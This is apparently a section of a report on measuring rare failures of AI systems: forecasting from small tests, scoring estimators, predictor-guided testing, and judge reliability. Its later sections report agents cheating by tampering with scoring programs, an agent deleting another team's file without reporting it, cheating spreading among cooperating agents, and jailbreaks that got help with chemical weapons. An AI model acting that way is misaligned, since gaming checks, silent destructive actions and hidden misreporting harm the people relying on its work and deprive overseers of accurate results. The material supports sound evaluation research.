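Each forecast is based on the ten most dangerous requests in the test, so a different sample can change it considerably. The forecast can also miss a separate kind of failure if the test is too small to include it. If one user in 50,000 types a phrase that always makes the system fail, a test of 1,000 requests will almost certainly not contain the phrase, and the other results will not reveal the failure.

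The forecasts also assume that users will send the same kinds of requests as the testers did. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when requests change. Their largest forecasts covered deployments 1,000 times the size of the test, which is still far short of billions of requests.

Angell and colleagues tried a related forecast with their own failure-rate estimates, which count any harmful answer instead of one specific sentence. They used 30 percent of the reworded requests to accurately predict the worst failure rates among the other 70 percent. But they split the rewordings at random, so most of the original requests probably had rewordings in both groups. Predicting failures on entirely new requests may be harder.

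### What counts as a good estimate?

A tester comparing methods for estimating rare failures has to decide how bad each kind of error is. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) shows that this decision can change which method comes out best.

The experiments used very small language models, with one, two or four layers, and estimated how often a random input would make a particular word the model's top prediction. The true rates ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Earlier researchers had measured them by running about 4 billion random inputs, which would take far too much computation with a large model.

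Some existing methods search for inputs that trigger the event, but they often found none and gave an estimate of exactly zero. A common scoring method then gives an infinite penalty, which makes methods hard to compare. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite at zero and has an adjustable penalty for estimates that are too low. Estimates ten times too high and ten times too low receive about the same penalty at one setting, while at another the low estimate's penalty is nearly five times as large.

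They compared two methods that work on the model's internal activations instead of searching through inputs. Their own method breaks a very rare event into more common steps, much as nine successive one-in-ten events have a combined probability of one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, it did best on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized heavily, an older method did better because it tends to overestimate.

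A developer deciding whether to release a system may reasonably prefer the kind of error the older method makes, but someone choosing which of many alarms to investigate may not. Neither method has been shown to work on a large model, or on harmful answers rather than single words.

### Learning from weaker versions

Another way to run fewer tests is to predict where a system will fail. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) did this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* with a program that drove a simulated car and another that kept a simulated humanoid standing. After training, a typical humanoid program fell only once in 110,000 episodes, too rarely to learn from. Earlier versions had fallen much more often, so the researchers used records from training to teach a neural network which starting conditions were likely to cause a failure.

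To find a failure, they drew many random starting conditions, ran the program on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the program failed. To estimate the failure rate, they tested risky conditions more often and used importance sampling to correct for this. The table gives the number of episodes for each task. A rate estimate had to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95 percent of the time.

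| Task | Random testing | With the predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a driving failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Find a humanoid failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |
| Estimate the driving failure rate | 11,000 | 750 | about 14-fold |
| Estimate the humanoid failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34-fold |

The first two rows give medians over five trained programs. The savings are much larger for finding a failure than for estimating the failure rate, because one weak spot is enough to find a failure, while an estimate has to cover all the weak spots in the right proportions.

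The predictor also helped Uesato and colleagues choose between 50 versions of the humanoid program. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The version chosen using the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

The predictor would mislead a tester if the final system failed in ways that its earlier versions did not. The tests would then concentrate on old weaknesses and rarely reach the new ones. The reverse problem occurs when an attacker trained on a strong target misses a weak one's failures. Simply replaying the situations that caused failures during training is riskier still. For one of the humanoid programs, this method found no failures, although the program could still fail.

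Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones. If the random tests find several failures, the tester uses the estimate from those tests. Otherwise, the tester uses the predictor's estimate. At worst, this takes twice as many tests as random testing alone.

### Counting how often AI agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks when no attacker is involved, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. Each model's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage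 deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

The rates ranged from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan also publishes results under attack, so readers can compare the two kinds of measurement for some models.

| Model | Jailbreak attempts that got help with chemical weapons | Runs with cheating on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
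| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 8.0% |

The models rank in the same order on both tests, which suggests that resistance to attack and good behaviour in ordinary work may go together. But three models is a very small sample, and the gaps between them differ across the two tests. Gemini 4 Neon's rate is about four times GPT-6.2 Astra's under attack and ten times on ordinary tasks.

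An average doesn't show whether an agent always cheats in a few scenarios or occasionally in all of them, as with the consistent and erratic targets compared earlier. Five runs of a variant can reveal consistent cheating but can't rule out occasional cheating. The 3/n rule is inaccurate with so few runs, and the exact upper bound on the cheating rate after five clean runs is 45 percent. Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios, so the averages are better for comparing models than for predicting how often an agent will cheat when working for a particular company.

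Agents that work together may cheat much more often than the same agents tested alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate do it. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Failures in such a system cluster, so a tester applying the 3/n rule should count each team as one run.

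### Combining random tests with attacks

An attacker can find rare failures that random tests miss. But Jones and colleagues point out that it may also find a failure too rare to matter in practice, or miss a common one because it searched the wrong kinds of input.

When an attacker finds a new kind of failure, a tester can look for ordinary requests that resemble the attack and estimate how often they cause the same failure. Random tests can also help guide an attacker. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose between a cheap attacker with many tries and an expensive one with fewer. They chose the better attacker in 63 percent of 223 settings, compared with 54 percent for always making the more common choice. When the two attackers' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time.

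#### An unreliable judge spoils both

All these methods need a person or a program to decide what counts as a failure. False alarms can mislead a learning attacker, and they also inflate the measured failure rate. They matter more when real failures are rarer.

Counting requests with at least one failure magnifies the effect of the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 has a 63 percent chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 safe answers. Some of the harmful answers that Angell and colleagues counted may therefore be the judge's mistakes. Their results for Olmo 3 limit how many, because only 17.9 percent of its requests had any flagged answer. If all of those flags were mistakes, the judge's error rate on Olmo's answers would be about 1 in 50,000. The same error rate would explain only a small part of Llama 3.1 8B's 74.0 percent, though a judge may make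 more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's.

A judge can also miss failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before applying the 3/n rule to a trial that found none. If a judge catches only half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after n runs with no detected failures doubles to 6/n.

Missed failures can be common. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit of 1,518 runs by 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. When models were not instructed against cheating, 37.1 percent of passing runs involved it. Earlier audits of similar tasks had reported cheating in 0.3 percent of all runs and 3.4 percent of successful ones. The audits covered different models and counted different things, so closer inspection does not explain the whole gap.

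A tester can usually check the few flagged answers by hand, but finding failures the judge missed is harder. Even if a person checks 1,000 answers that the judge passed and finds nothing wrong, up to 0.3 percent of the passed answers could still be failures, which may be far above the rate the tester is trying to measure. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on people or a judge model by building shortcuts into the tasks that software can detect when an agent uses them. The count is reliable for those shortcuts, but cheating that nobody planned for could still go unnoticed.
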